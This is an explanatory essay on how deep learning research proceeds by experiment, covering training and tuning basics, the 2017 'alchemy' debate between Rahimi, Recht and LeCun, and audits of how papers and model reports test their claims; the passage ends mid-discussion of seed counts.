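# Trial and Error or Explanation in Deep Learning Research

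## How neural networks are designed and tested

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Most current systems for translating text, recognising images and holding conversations use it. Researchers learn mainly by experiment. They change a network's design, train it and measure whether it performs better. They have argued publicly about how much this method explains since at least 2017, when the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a conference talk. The argument is hard to follow without knowing how a typical experiment works and what conclusions its result supports.

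### Networks and training

A neural network is a chain of simple operations on lists of numbers. An image, for instance, enters as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. The unit then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

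Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep learning system into four ingredients. The architecture is the fixed plan of the network: which operations it contains and how they connect. The data are a collection of inputs, usually paired with right answers. The objective is a formula for the loss, the number that training tries to lower, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. The learning rule determines how the weights change at each step, and the usual one is some form of gradient descent:

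θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise with a small increase in each weight. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient therefore moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The multiple, η, is called the learning rate. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

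A network with a single weight w illustrates this. It predicts wx and is trained on one example, with input x = 2 and correct answer 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)², so the right weight is 3. At w = 1, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. A learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3. If the learning rate is 0.3, the first step moves the weight from 1 to 5.8 and raises the loss to 31.36, and every later step raises it further.

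Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, are settings that the researcher chooses before training and that the network does not learn from data. In the one-weight case, algebra gives the best learning rate. Each step multiplies the distance from the right weight by 1 − 2ηx², so a rate of 1/(2x²), here 0.125, reaches the answer in one step. For an input of 4, the same formula gives a rate of 1/32. Analytical understanding means an explanation of this sort, one that follows mathematically from the equations of the network and its training. No formula directly gives the best learning rate for networks of practical size, so researchers tune it by training with many settings and keeping the best.

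### The research loop

A researcher with an idea for an improvement needs a baseline, the existing method to compare it against. The idea usually concerns one separable component of the architecture or training method, such as a normalization layer, which rescales the numbers passing between layers to a standard range, or an optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes. The researcher trains the network with and without the change, compares the scores, and keeps or drops the change. *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, Google's guide for practitioners, describes this loop in four steps: pick a goal, design the experiments, learn from the results, and decide whether to adopt the change. Google advises adopting only improvements that outweigh the complexity they add.

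The scores usually come from a benchmark, a shared task with data and a way of scoring results. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes the method. The data is split into a training set and a test set, competitors do anything they like with the first, and their models are ranked on the second. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats beating the best existing score as the main way to justify a new algorithm. Hardt reports that the ranking of image classifiers on one dataset largely holds on others, while their accuracies do not carry over even between similar datasets. A claim that a model beats a baseline therefore generalizes better than a claim about its accuracy. He does not extend this finding to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models, where adding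 a few weak models can change the order of the top ones.

The standard textbook method is to tune on a validation set, kept separate from the training data, and to save the test set for the final report. Many well-known projects have instead tuned and reported on the same data. To measure the effect, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each network they drew 30 random settings, chose the best by validation score and the best by test score, and compared the two on the test set. Choosing by test score inflated the reported accuracy on every task. The gain was small compared with the variation caused by how the data were split, and the ranking of the networks barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set.

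Developers of large language models follow the same cycle of trial and testing, at much greater expense. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Its engineers did much of their testing on a smaller network, which took about a day and a half to train on eight processors. They changed one thing at a time, and their rule was to add any change that helped to the baseline for the next test. They call each such trial an ablation, though the word strictly means an experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures the change.

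SmolLM3 needed more than 100 ablations, which together with debugging took 161,280 processor hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. Researchers call this amount of calculation "compute" and measure it in processor hours or arithmetic operations. The largest companies use a much larger share of their compute for experiments. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about a tenth of that going to the final training runs of the models it released.

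Hugging Face points out that a lower loss does not necessarily mean a more capable model. A network training on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one training on ordinary web pages because encyclopedia text is easier to predict. Its engineers therefore checked both the loss and a set of benchmark scores. They were willing to rule out a change for a large model if it hurt a small one, but if it helped the small one, they tested it in longer training before accepting it.

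### Sixty runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a deeper network makes fewer mistakes in classifying photographs. She tries four depths and five learning rates, training each combination with three seeds, for a total of 60 runs. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The table shows invented results for the percentage of mistakes on the validation set, averaged over the three seeds. "Diverged" means that the loss grew without limit, as it did in the one-weight network at a rate of 0.3.

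| Learning rate | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.001 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 0.003 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 8.8 | diverged |
| 0.03 | 7.9 | 9.5 | diverged | diverged |

In the best single run, the network has 16 layers, a learning rate of 0.003 and an error of 6.3 percent. She now knows that this network, with these settings, can reach that error on these photographs. If she only needs a working classifier, she can check this one on the test set and stop.

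The figure probably makes the setting look better than it is, since she picked the lowest of sixty and the lowest result is usually partly luck. The other two seeds at the same setting gave 6.6 and 6.9. The runner-up, also with 16 layers, averages 6.9, so the gap between the two settings is smaller than the spread between seeds within one of them. Three seeds are too few to tell with any confidence which setting is better. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) measures this problem for schedules, the plans by which the learning rate changes during training. Its reference was a ranking of candidate schedules with 100 seeds each. A ranking from one seed missed 41 percent of the reference's top 100, a ranking from ten seeds missed 25 percent, and even a ranking from a second set of 100 seeds missed 17 percent.

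The table also does not show that 16 layers are better than 32. The 32-layer network did best at the lowest learning rate she tried, and it might do even better at 0.0001. Google regards a best point near the edge of the range as a sign that the search was too narrow.

Testing every depth at a single learning rate would have misled her. At a fixed rate of 0.0003, the deepest network wins easily, but at 0.01 the 8-layer network looks best and the 32-layer network does very badly. Google's guide uses this same comparison to explain why a researcher must tune the learning rate separately for each depth. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, also recommends that a baseline ideally get as much tuning as the new method.

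She can use her next runs to try more seeds or more settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on which to choose, although it studied programs that learn from recordings how to control robots or play games. It paired ten learning algorithms with 114 datasets and tried up to 200 settings for most pairs. In 92 percent of the pairs analysed, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, they varied about equally. So trying new settings is more informative at the start, and extra seeds matter once only a few good settings remain. In the robot-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. She has tried only five settings per depth, which is weak evidence about the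 effect of depth.

If 16 layers turns out to be best, the researcher cannot tell from the sixty runs why it is, or whether it would also be best for wider networks or larger photographs.

### Recipe, regularity and explanation

A paper based on such experiments can offer a method that works, a pattern that describes the results, or an explanation that predicts new ones. A hypothetical component, here called a damper, illustrates the difference. In many networks, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. The damper multiplies each layer's output by a fixed number s before the layer adds it to the total.

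The recipe might be to put dampers with s = 0.25 into the 16-layer network, which lowers the error from 6.6 to 6.0 percent. An ablation supports it, because the error returns to 6.6 percent when the researcher removes the dampers. Other people can use the recipe without knowing anything more, provided that they have all of it. But the introduction to Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* says that people rarely write down the recipes they really use, and that papers gloss over the process to tell a cleaner story.

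Now the researcher tunes s at several depths and finds that the best value is 0.5 for 4 layers, 0.25 for 16 and 0.125 for 64. The formula s = 1/√depth fits all three. This regularity is useful because it gives an estimate of about 0.17 for a 36-layer network that nobody has trained. The best-known regularities in deep learning are scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, amount of data or compute. But the fit alone doesn't show where a formula will stop holding.

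One possible explanation is that deep networks train badly without dampers because the running total of the layers' outputs grows too large. Suppose the outputs at the start of training behave like independent random numbers of typical size 1. The sum of L such numbers has a typical size of √L, because positive and negative values partly cancel. Dampers multiply each output by s, so the typical size of the total becomes s√L, which equals 1 exactly when s = 1/√L.

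The explanation also leads to predictions that the fitted formula does not. If the layers all added nearly the same thing, nothing would cancel, the total would grow in proportion to L, and the best s would be 1/L. For 16 layers, that is about 0.06 instead of 0.25. The researcher can build such a network and check. If the best value stays at 0.25, the explanation is wrong, however well the formula fitted before. She can also test the explanation without algebra by leaving the dampers in, enlarging the running total in some other way, and checking whether the error comes back. An explanation in this sense accounts for why a component has its effect and predicts what happens when conditions change. It may rest on experiments alone, and it becomes analytical understanding when someone derives it from the equations.

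The demand for predictions under changed conditions comes from the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the philosopher James Woodward's theory that an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The encyclopedia's example of a narrow generalization is Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch. The law gives correct answers to such questions until someone stretches the spring too far. Newton's law of gravitation gives correct answers over a much wider range, but it also fails where the effects of general relativity matter. On this view, the difference between a regularity and an explanation is partly one of degree, and a formula that still holds after many deliberate changes of condition has gone some way toward being an explanation.

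Researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value at every step of a neural network's training, and can rerun the training with one thing changed. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain, as Jamie Simon remarked in an interview with Imbue, the AI company that supported the work on the theory paper. Even so, explanations are hard to find, and Simon and colleagues name complexity as the central obstacle. It begins with as few as two weights. If a network predicts w₂w₁x, the gradient for w₁ contains w₂, so the best step for either weight depends on the current value of the other. A large language model has billions of weights that depend on each other in this way, and its data is text written by people. In the same interview, Daniel Kunin said that an engineer designs a bridge itself, while the designer of a network designs only the process that will produce it.

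## The charge of alchemy and the replies to it

Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy at the 2017 NIPS conference, one of the field's largest meetings. He and Benjamin Recht had won its "test of time" award for an older paper on random features, a shortcut for running a well-understood family of methods on large datasets. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that the field depended more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly.

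He and Recht soon explained themselves in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They wrote that they had not meant "alchemy" as an insult, since it is a method that produces practical results. They wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention". They considered better empiricism the most important part of rigor, ahead of more mathematical theory. Empiricism in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked. They asked instead for controlled experiments like those in physics, changing one factor at a time to explain a puzzling effect.

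In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht took back some of the talk's evidence that gradient descent can be erratic. In one example, training broke down after a change in how a program rounded numbers. The program used Adam, a popular optimizer that scales each weight change by a running average of past squared gradients. Its setting β₂, normally 0.999, is the share of the old average kept at each step, and after t steps Adam corrects the average by dividing it by 1 − β₂ᵗ. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so the program divided by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was a software bug, not a flaw in the algorithm. They stood by two other cases, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions.

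They also rechecked a small experiment in which gradient descent stalled on a two-layer network before reaching a minimum. A colleague had pointed out that the problem's condition number, which measures how unevenly it stretches different directions, seemed high at 10²⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so rounding errors alone might explain the failure. Rahimi and Recht saw similar behaviour at 10⁵, where rounding is a much less likely cause, but slow progress is normal at such values. If a loss curves 100,000 times more sharply in one direction than in another, gradient descent with a learning rate small enough for the steep direction needs more than 50,000 steps to cover two-thirds of the distance in the flat one.

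Their most interesting argument is that practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so the architectures that stay in use suit those optimizers. A new optimizer may then lower the training loss faster and still give worse results on test data. If they are right, comparing two optimizers on a familiar architecture favours the older one.

### LeCun's objection

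Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He agreed that understanding is good, but said that inventing new methods, "and yes, new tricks", is another important goal. He listed historical cases in which a working device came before its theory. He also argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance.

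LeCun also thought the criticism was dangerous. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, which means that it can have many separate dips, and no theorem guaranteed that gradient descent would find a good one. He wrote that researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, and turned to convex methods, whose loss has no separate dips. He counted random features, for which Rahimi and Recht won their award, among the methods that had distracted researchers. He compared choosing methods because theory covers them to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

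This is a good argument against rejecting whatever lacks a proof, but Rahimi and Recht had not proposed that. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that the problem was pedagogy and that "math for math's sake won't help". Experts like LeCun had built good intuitions by running more experiments than almost anyone, while newcomers saw only whole models that seemed to work by magic. Rahimi wanted the experts to pass on what they knew as simple experiments and simple theorems about small building blocks. LeCun had advised him to fix the problem himself. Moritz Hardt had given him the same advice a year earlier, and Rahimi had found it hard to make progress with a small group.

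LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than their exchange suggests, because they meant different things by rigor. LeCun was defending the field against a demand for theory, while Rahimi and Recht mainly wanted controlled experiments, which LeCun did not object to. The talk invited the confusion by referring to "rigor police" and naming four researchers for the role. In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht had to explain that they meant an inner voice and that nobody wanted a squad of theorists. The two sides did disagree about priorities. LeCun feared that public criticism would drive people away from productive methods, while Rahimi and Recht thought the lack of explanations was already making researchers less productive.

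In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with LeCun about practical work. He quoted a warning by Jack Edmonds, from the paper that defined polynomial time, against letting a rigid criterion hold back useful algorithms. But he defended theory for researchers who want to understand the subject and aren't in a hurry for practical results. They can sensibly start with the simple cases they can analyse and work outwards. This defence depends on results about very simple networks carrying over, at least in part, to the ones that people use.

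### Four separate claims

The word was still in use when the Institute for Advanced Study held a panel called *Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?* with LeCun and Zachary Lipton, a critic of the field's research habits. By then people were using "alchemy" for several complaints that need different evidence. Four matter most here, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
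|---|---|---|
| (a) Many reported gains come from tuning | Gains shrink or vanish when the baseline gets as much tuning as the new method | Most gains survive equal tuning |
| (b) Researchers adopt components without knowing why they work | Experiments contradict the reasons that the inventors gave | The inventors' reasons correctly predict when a component helps |
| (c) Analysis would give better or cheaper designs | Designs or settings derived from equations match the best ones found by search, for less compute | Derived designs keep losing to searched ones at the same cost |
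| (d) Large experiments add little knowledge | Their results fail to carry over to new sizes, data and tasks | Formulas fitted to them predict runs that nobody has yet done |

Tuning can create a gain even when researchers are honest. Cooper, Lu and colleagues point out in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that searching one range of hyperparameters can show that one algorithm beats another, while searching a different range shows the opposite. Reporting only the best run has a similar effect. If two methods are equally good and their scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of twenty runs of the new method will, on average, beat the typical baseline run by nearly 1.9 standard deviations. The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, quoted in *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics*, regards making a deep learning method work on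 a dataset as a very weak statistical test, because researchers adjust hyperparameters by hand and report the best of several experiments. A well-tuned system may still give its users a lower error, but the paper attributes the improvement to the wrong cause.

Benchmark scores cannot settle whether anyone knows why a component works. Rahimi and Recht themselves said that batch normalization, a widely used normalization layer, worked amazingly well but that they did not understand it. Testing claim (b) requires an experiment that changes the supposed cause and leaves the rest of the component unchanged.

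The claim that analysis would produce better designs goes further than the addendum. David Donoho (2023), a Stanford statistician, argues for a version of it in *Data Science at the Singularity*. He says that architectures with a clearer mathematical basis, and which need much less computation, could have delivered the same improvement as AlexNet, the network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest started the rush into deep learning. The comparison somewhat favors the alternatives, because nobody had entered one in 2012 and their designers later knew what score they had to reach. Donoho adds that the field gives little credit for doing almost as well with far less computation. If so, a shortage of such designs in the literature is weak evidence that they don't exist.

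Donoho is also scathing about the results of large experiments, saying that performance improves with resources either logarithmically or as a power law with an exponent close to zero, "behavior as bad as I've ever seen documented". With an exponent of 0.05, for instance, halving the loss takes about a million times the resources, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. But his objection here is to the amount of resources required. Researchers found the pattern by running large experiments, and it is steady enough for Donoho to draw economic conclusions from it, which is some evidence against claim (d).

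### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known defence of relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and reward. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have won by a large margin. He says most researchers work as if the available computation were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

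In each of Sutton's cases, he says, built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. Chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 was based on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical systems beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

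Sutton's four successes were chosen in hindsight, so they don't show how often people tried each approach. His account of vision also contains a partial exception, because he notes that modern networks still use convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, which retains some very general knowledge about images, namely the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears.

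Donoho disputes the premise about cheap computation. He says that Moore's law, the long trend toward denser and cheaper chips, stopped holding about a decade before he wrote, and that while it lasted it depended on clever ideas that made computers worth buying. His main example is the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm from the 1960s that breaks a signal into its frequencies. It takes about n log n steps where the direct method takes n². For a million measurements, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, or some 50,000 times fewer. The example shows how much a mathematical idea can help, but it is hardly a counterexample to Sutton, because the transform is itself a general method and contains no knowledge of speech or pictures. Donoho also predicted that brute force was unlikely to succeed in the coming decade as it had in the last. Three years later, models are far more capable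 and their developers are still scaling up, so the forecast has not held up well so far, although better algorithms also contributed to the improvement.

Sutton's essay is less relevant to the charge of alchemy than people who cite it tend to assume. He objects to building knowledge of a particular task, such as chess or speech recognition, into a program, whereas knowing why an optimizer works is knowledge about training. A derivation of how the learning rate should change with a network's width would put nothing about the task into the network, and it would make large runs cheaper to set up. Sutton's argument applies to such work only through his remark that time spent on one approach is taken from the other.

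### Shared code and public contests

Donoho criticizes scaling, but he is one of the strongest defenders of the field's trial and error. He argues that progress came quickly because researchers share data, share code that anyone can rerun, and compete on common tasks with public leaderboards. He calls this combination "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes, change it and post a better score, and good ideas spread quickly because thousands of people do this. All three practices are necessary. The million-dollar Netflix contest had data and a leaderboard, but code was not widely shared, so competitors could not build on each other's methods. Donoho also argues that without deep learning, the same process could have produced striking progress with some other technique.

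That last claim is hard to test because money and compute grew along with sharing. By Donoho's own account, the CASP contests in predicting protein shapes have followed all three practices rigorously for three decades. Performance improved gradually, then jumped when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered with what he calls overwhelming computational resources. Sharing and competition were not enough for fast progress in this case, though they may be necessary.

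Donoho acknowledges that papers in this style document only what a specific workflow does on a specific dataset, by a specific measure, using public code. He calls this "an extremely limited agenda for research discussion", but says that in exchange the literature is simply true, because it records actual runs. The method also drops the counterfactuals of traditional science, the what-if questions that an explanation has to answer. Donoho therefore gives a good account of how the field can advance quickly, but he does not refute claim (b).

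Recht, Rahimi's partner in the alchemy talk, now defends much of this culture. He wrote "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility", one of the sixteen discussions published with Donoho's article and listed by the statistician Andrew Gelman in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) calls frictionless reproducibility the primary driver of progress in machine learning. He opposes making researchers report significance tests, arguing that classical statistics has given the field bad advice and that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. He thinks readers don't need 90 pages of robustness checks, because they can run the code and decide for themselves. The only rule he wants is a stronger norm of openness in code, data and models.

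Running the code shows whether a method works but not why, and in 2017 Recht called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. He is still interested in explanation, but much of that interest has shifted to the research culture itself, and he wants to know why sharing and competing succeed so well. His defence also applies to less of the field than it once did because, as he says, researchers can learn little about a closed commercial model, or even about one with public weights if its training data are secret.

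Benchmarks could also reward the wrong thing. In a discussion that Gelman reprints, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman agrees that sharing has helped but worries about how much of the success is specific to standard tests. She had just seen a graph on which certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input will not change a model's prediction, had hardly improved in seven or eight years.

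Moritz Hardt concedes most of this in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He lists the standard objections, including narrow goals, gaming and models that exploit quirks of the data, and writes, "All of this is true." Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, and more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. According to the textbooks, years of competition on the same test data should have made the results worthless.

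There is fairly good evidence that it did not. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly on one set of held-out data, while a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper compares the two rankings and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. ImageNet was in use for much longer than a contest lasts, and for that case Hardt cites ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to match ImageNet's size but otherwise be as unlike it as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on ImageNot from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

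These results count against the crudest form of claim (a), that winners merely fit the quirks of one test set. They don't show whether a model wins because of its architecture or because its authors tuned it carefully, and they don't explain why it wins. Hardt himself calls the success of benchmarks more an observation made in hindsight than a scientific lesson. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a field in which anything goes and benchmarks are the only check, which makes it important to learn when benchmarks fail.

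That check is less reliable for language models, because nobody outside the developer knows whether a model was trained on material like the test. Hardt suggests training every model briefly on the same task data before comparing them. *Position* (2025), a paper that presents AI competitions as the gold standard, favours tests in which no question closely resembles anything in the training data. In that paper, rigor means testing models on unfamiliar questions, a third sense of the word that neither Rahimi nor LeCun had in mind.

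### Ideas and the signatures they predict

In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) criticizes both benchmark-driven work and idealized theory. Benchmark-driven work shows what performs well but mostly ignores the mechanism. Idealized theory proves what must hold under assumptions such as infinite width but rarely predicts what anyone should observe in a real network. He argues that both neglect the question of what we should see if a given idea about the mechanism is right.

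He proposes that researchers start from an idea, meaning a claim about how or why a system behaves, with a stated scope. They derive a signature from it, which is a measurable pattern that the idea predicts in realistic networks. They then design an experiment to detect that pattern, including control cases where it should be absent. One of his examples concerns the margin, roughly how far a network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the nearest wrong one, adjusted for the size of the weights. Theory for simple models predicts that gradient descent keeps moving toward the largest margin even after the model gets every training example right. The signature is a margin that keeps growing after training error reaches zero. In 2020, Lyu and Li reported this growth, which a benchmark score would not have revealed, in networks trained on small images.

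This is close to what Rahimi and Recht had asked for nine years earlier, but it adds a procedure. The procedure doesn't guarantee a good test, as Diaz-Rodriguez's hypothetical study shows. The hypothesis in that study is that attention, the operation by which language models combine information from different words, makes a model stick more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. The signature of this effect is that prompt and output become more similar as prompts grow from 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three language models show the rise in similarity, while a simple network without attention does not. But a longer prompt also gives any competent model more information about the topic, and the simple network may fail to show the rise because it writes poorly. A better control would match the language models in size and training and differ only in attention.

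At the end of his paper, Diaz-Rodriguez considers an objection of this kind, that researchers might unconsciously tune a targeted experiment until it confirms their story, whereas a benchmark gain or a theorem is harder to manipulate. He answers that explicit signatures and negative controls can make targeted tests at least as rigorous. That depends on how firmly the researcher commits in advance, and he allows a signature to hold only on average, with "bounded exceptions". He does commit to treating a flat or falling trend in his case study as refuting the idea, but he gives no threshold for how strong the rise must be.

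Some readers may accept that benchmarks are flawed but still think a large field needs them to coordinate its work. Others may see idealized theory as the main route to general principles, even if it takes a long time to apply to modern systems. Diaz-Rodriguez would keep both benchmarks and idealized theory, provided that researchers connect them to ideas about how models behave. He also grants that some theory has value as mathematics, whether or not it explains any current model.

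His case rests partly on fairness, since small laboratories can afford a targeted experiment but not a record-breaking training run. Critics could reply that unequal resources are a matter for funding and policy and should not change what counts as good evidence. He thinks fairness and standards of evidence are inseparable, because standards that exclude many researchers also exclude their ideas. His reply is persuasive for claims that researchers can test on a small network, but it does not help with behaviour that appears only in very large ones.

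The remaining objection is that machine learning is engineering and should be judged by its working products. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that even in engineering, lasting progress depends on understanding mechanisms. LeCun's examples of devices that came before their theories are evidence against this, at least for the first version of an invention.

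## What audits of papers and surveys of researchers show

Claims (a) and (b), about gains from tuning and components adopted without a known reason, concern what researchers usually do. Examples can show that a habit exists but not how common it is, yet the best-known criticism of the field's papers relies on examples. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), which appeared within a year of the alchemy talk, describes four bad habits and gives examples of each.

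One habit is to present a guess as an explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalization attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly a drift during training in the numbers that pass between layers. The paper never defined a measure of this drift, but a later paper treated the problem as well known. Another habit is to credit a new architecture with a gain that came from tuning. Melis and colleagues retuned an old language model and found that it beat its successors. A third is "mathiness", mathematics that impresses readers without supporting the paper's claims. The paper on Adam, for instance, includes a theorem for convex losses, although neural networks have non-convex ones, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. The last is misleading language, such as calling a program "dermatologist-level" because it does well on test images similar to its training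 images, when dermatologists deal with far more varied circumstances.

The batch normalization case supports claim (b), and the retuned language model supports claim (a). But Lipton and Steinhardt chose cases from their own papers and from established researchers, to spare students who could not easily reply. They wrote for a debate, disclaimed any attempt at balance and only speculated that the habits were spreading. They also conceded that clean experiments can require too many resources. The AlexNet paper combined several techniques without ablations, and some of these later proved unnecessary, but delaying the paper to run those tests might not have been worthwhile.

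In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues later reviewed 107 survey papers from many branches of machine learning and found surprisingly consistent criticism of how researchers evaluate methods. The problems are therefore unlikely to be confined to a few papers, but the review doesn't show what share of papers have them.

### What developers test when they release a model

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines 40 technical reports that developers published with new language models, drawn at random from 64 linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's model library. Developers claimed no new architecture or training method in 12 of the reports and made 73 such claims in the other 28. For 19 claims (26 percent), they compared the model with and without the new part, keeping model size, data and number of training tokens the same. For another 20, the comparison changed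 other things as well. The remaining 34 claims had no comparison.

A few reports with long lists of claims lower the share. LongCat-Flash makes nine claims, none with a controlled comparison, and without it the share would be 30 percent. Eleven of the 28 reports give a controlled comparison for at least one claim, and four give one for every claim. One of the best is the report on OLMoE, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. To test whether many small experts work better than a few large ones, its developers made the experts smaller as they added more, which kept the total number of weights the same.

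The reports were weaker on other kinds of evidence:

| What the report contains | Reports out of 40 |
|---|---|
| More than one training run, or a spread across runs | 4 |
| Rival models rerun under one evaluation setup | 8 |
| Some or all rival scores copied from elsewhere | 22 |
| Number of training tokens | 29 |
| Compute used | 12 |
| Data mixture, in enough detail to rebuild it | 2 |

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, separately read and coded every report. They had to support each answer with a quotation, which a script then looked up in the text. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements, and no human checked the result. The first two models reached a kappa of 0.67 on whether a claim had a controlled test, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Seven of the 19 controlled comparisons depend on the third model's decision. If it was wrong about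 all seven, the share of controlled comparisons falls to 16 percent.

The audit bears on claim (a) because a report without a controlled comparison can't show that the new part caused the gain. Even the 19 good cases leave some doubt, since the criterion doesn't require both versions to be tuned equally. The audit provides less evidence about claim (b), because a developer can use a controlled comparison to show that a component helps without knowing why it does.

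Türkoğlu also compared the library's code for different models. The attention code of Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, differs from that of Meta's Llama in only four lines, apart from an option that is off by default. Those lines normalize two of the lists of numbers that attention compares. Qwen3's developers credit an earlier paper for the technique and give stable training as their reason for using it, but they don't show how much effect it has in Qwen3. The report on another model, OLMo 2, cites the origin of each architectural change and also shows its effect.

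All these counts cover only what developers wrote down. Hugging Face needed more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, and a company that publishes far less may have run just as many. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that papers leave work out. The researchers asked first authors how many graphics processors (GPUs) they had used, and could compare the answer with the published number for 140 papers. In 46 percent of cases the authors had used more GPUs than they reported, in 15 percent fewer, and in 39 percent the same number. Some respondents explained that they had used the extra GPUs for experiments left out of the paper.

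The authors were volunteers, recruited partly through social media, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field. If the unreported runs were extra tuning of the new method, published gains are less trustworthy than they look. If they were ablations, researchers know more about their components than an audit of papers can detect.

### Seeds and tuning

Surveys can cover work that papers omit. Bouthillier and Varoquaux questioned authors at two leading conferences for *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, with response rates of 36 and 49 percent. The vast majority of those who ran experiments tuned their hyperparameters, almost half of them by hand. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models to do so. A grid of 50 settings over four hyperparameters allows fewer than three values for each. Judging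 by the robot-control results of Omi and colleagues, such a search may be too small to rank algorithms reliably.

Most respondents said they also tuned their baselines, usually about four of them. This is evidence against the crudest version of claim (a), that researchers tune only their own method. It does not show that the baselines got equal effort, and people who neglect their baselines may be less likely to answer such a survey.

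The respondents typically reported four results per model on each task as a measure of variation. Four runs can confirm only a large gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on the reinforcement learning that follows a language model's main training, puts the requirement at about 100 seeds for each method to confirm a gain of 2 percentage points, and 16 seeds for a gain of 5 points. Both numbers fit a standard approximation:

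n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

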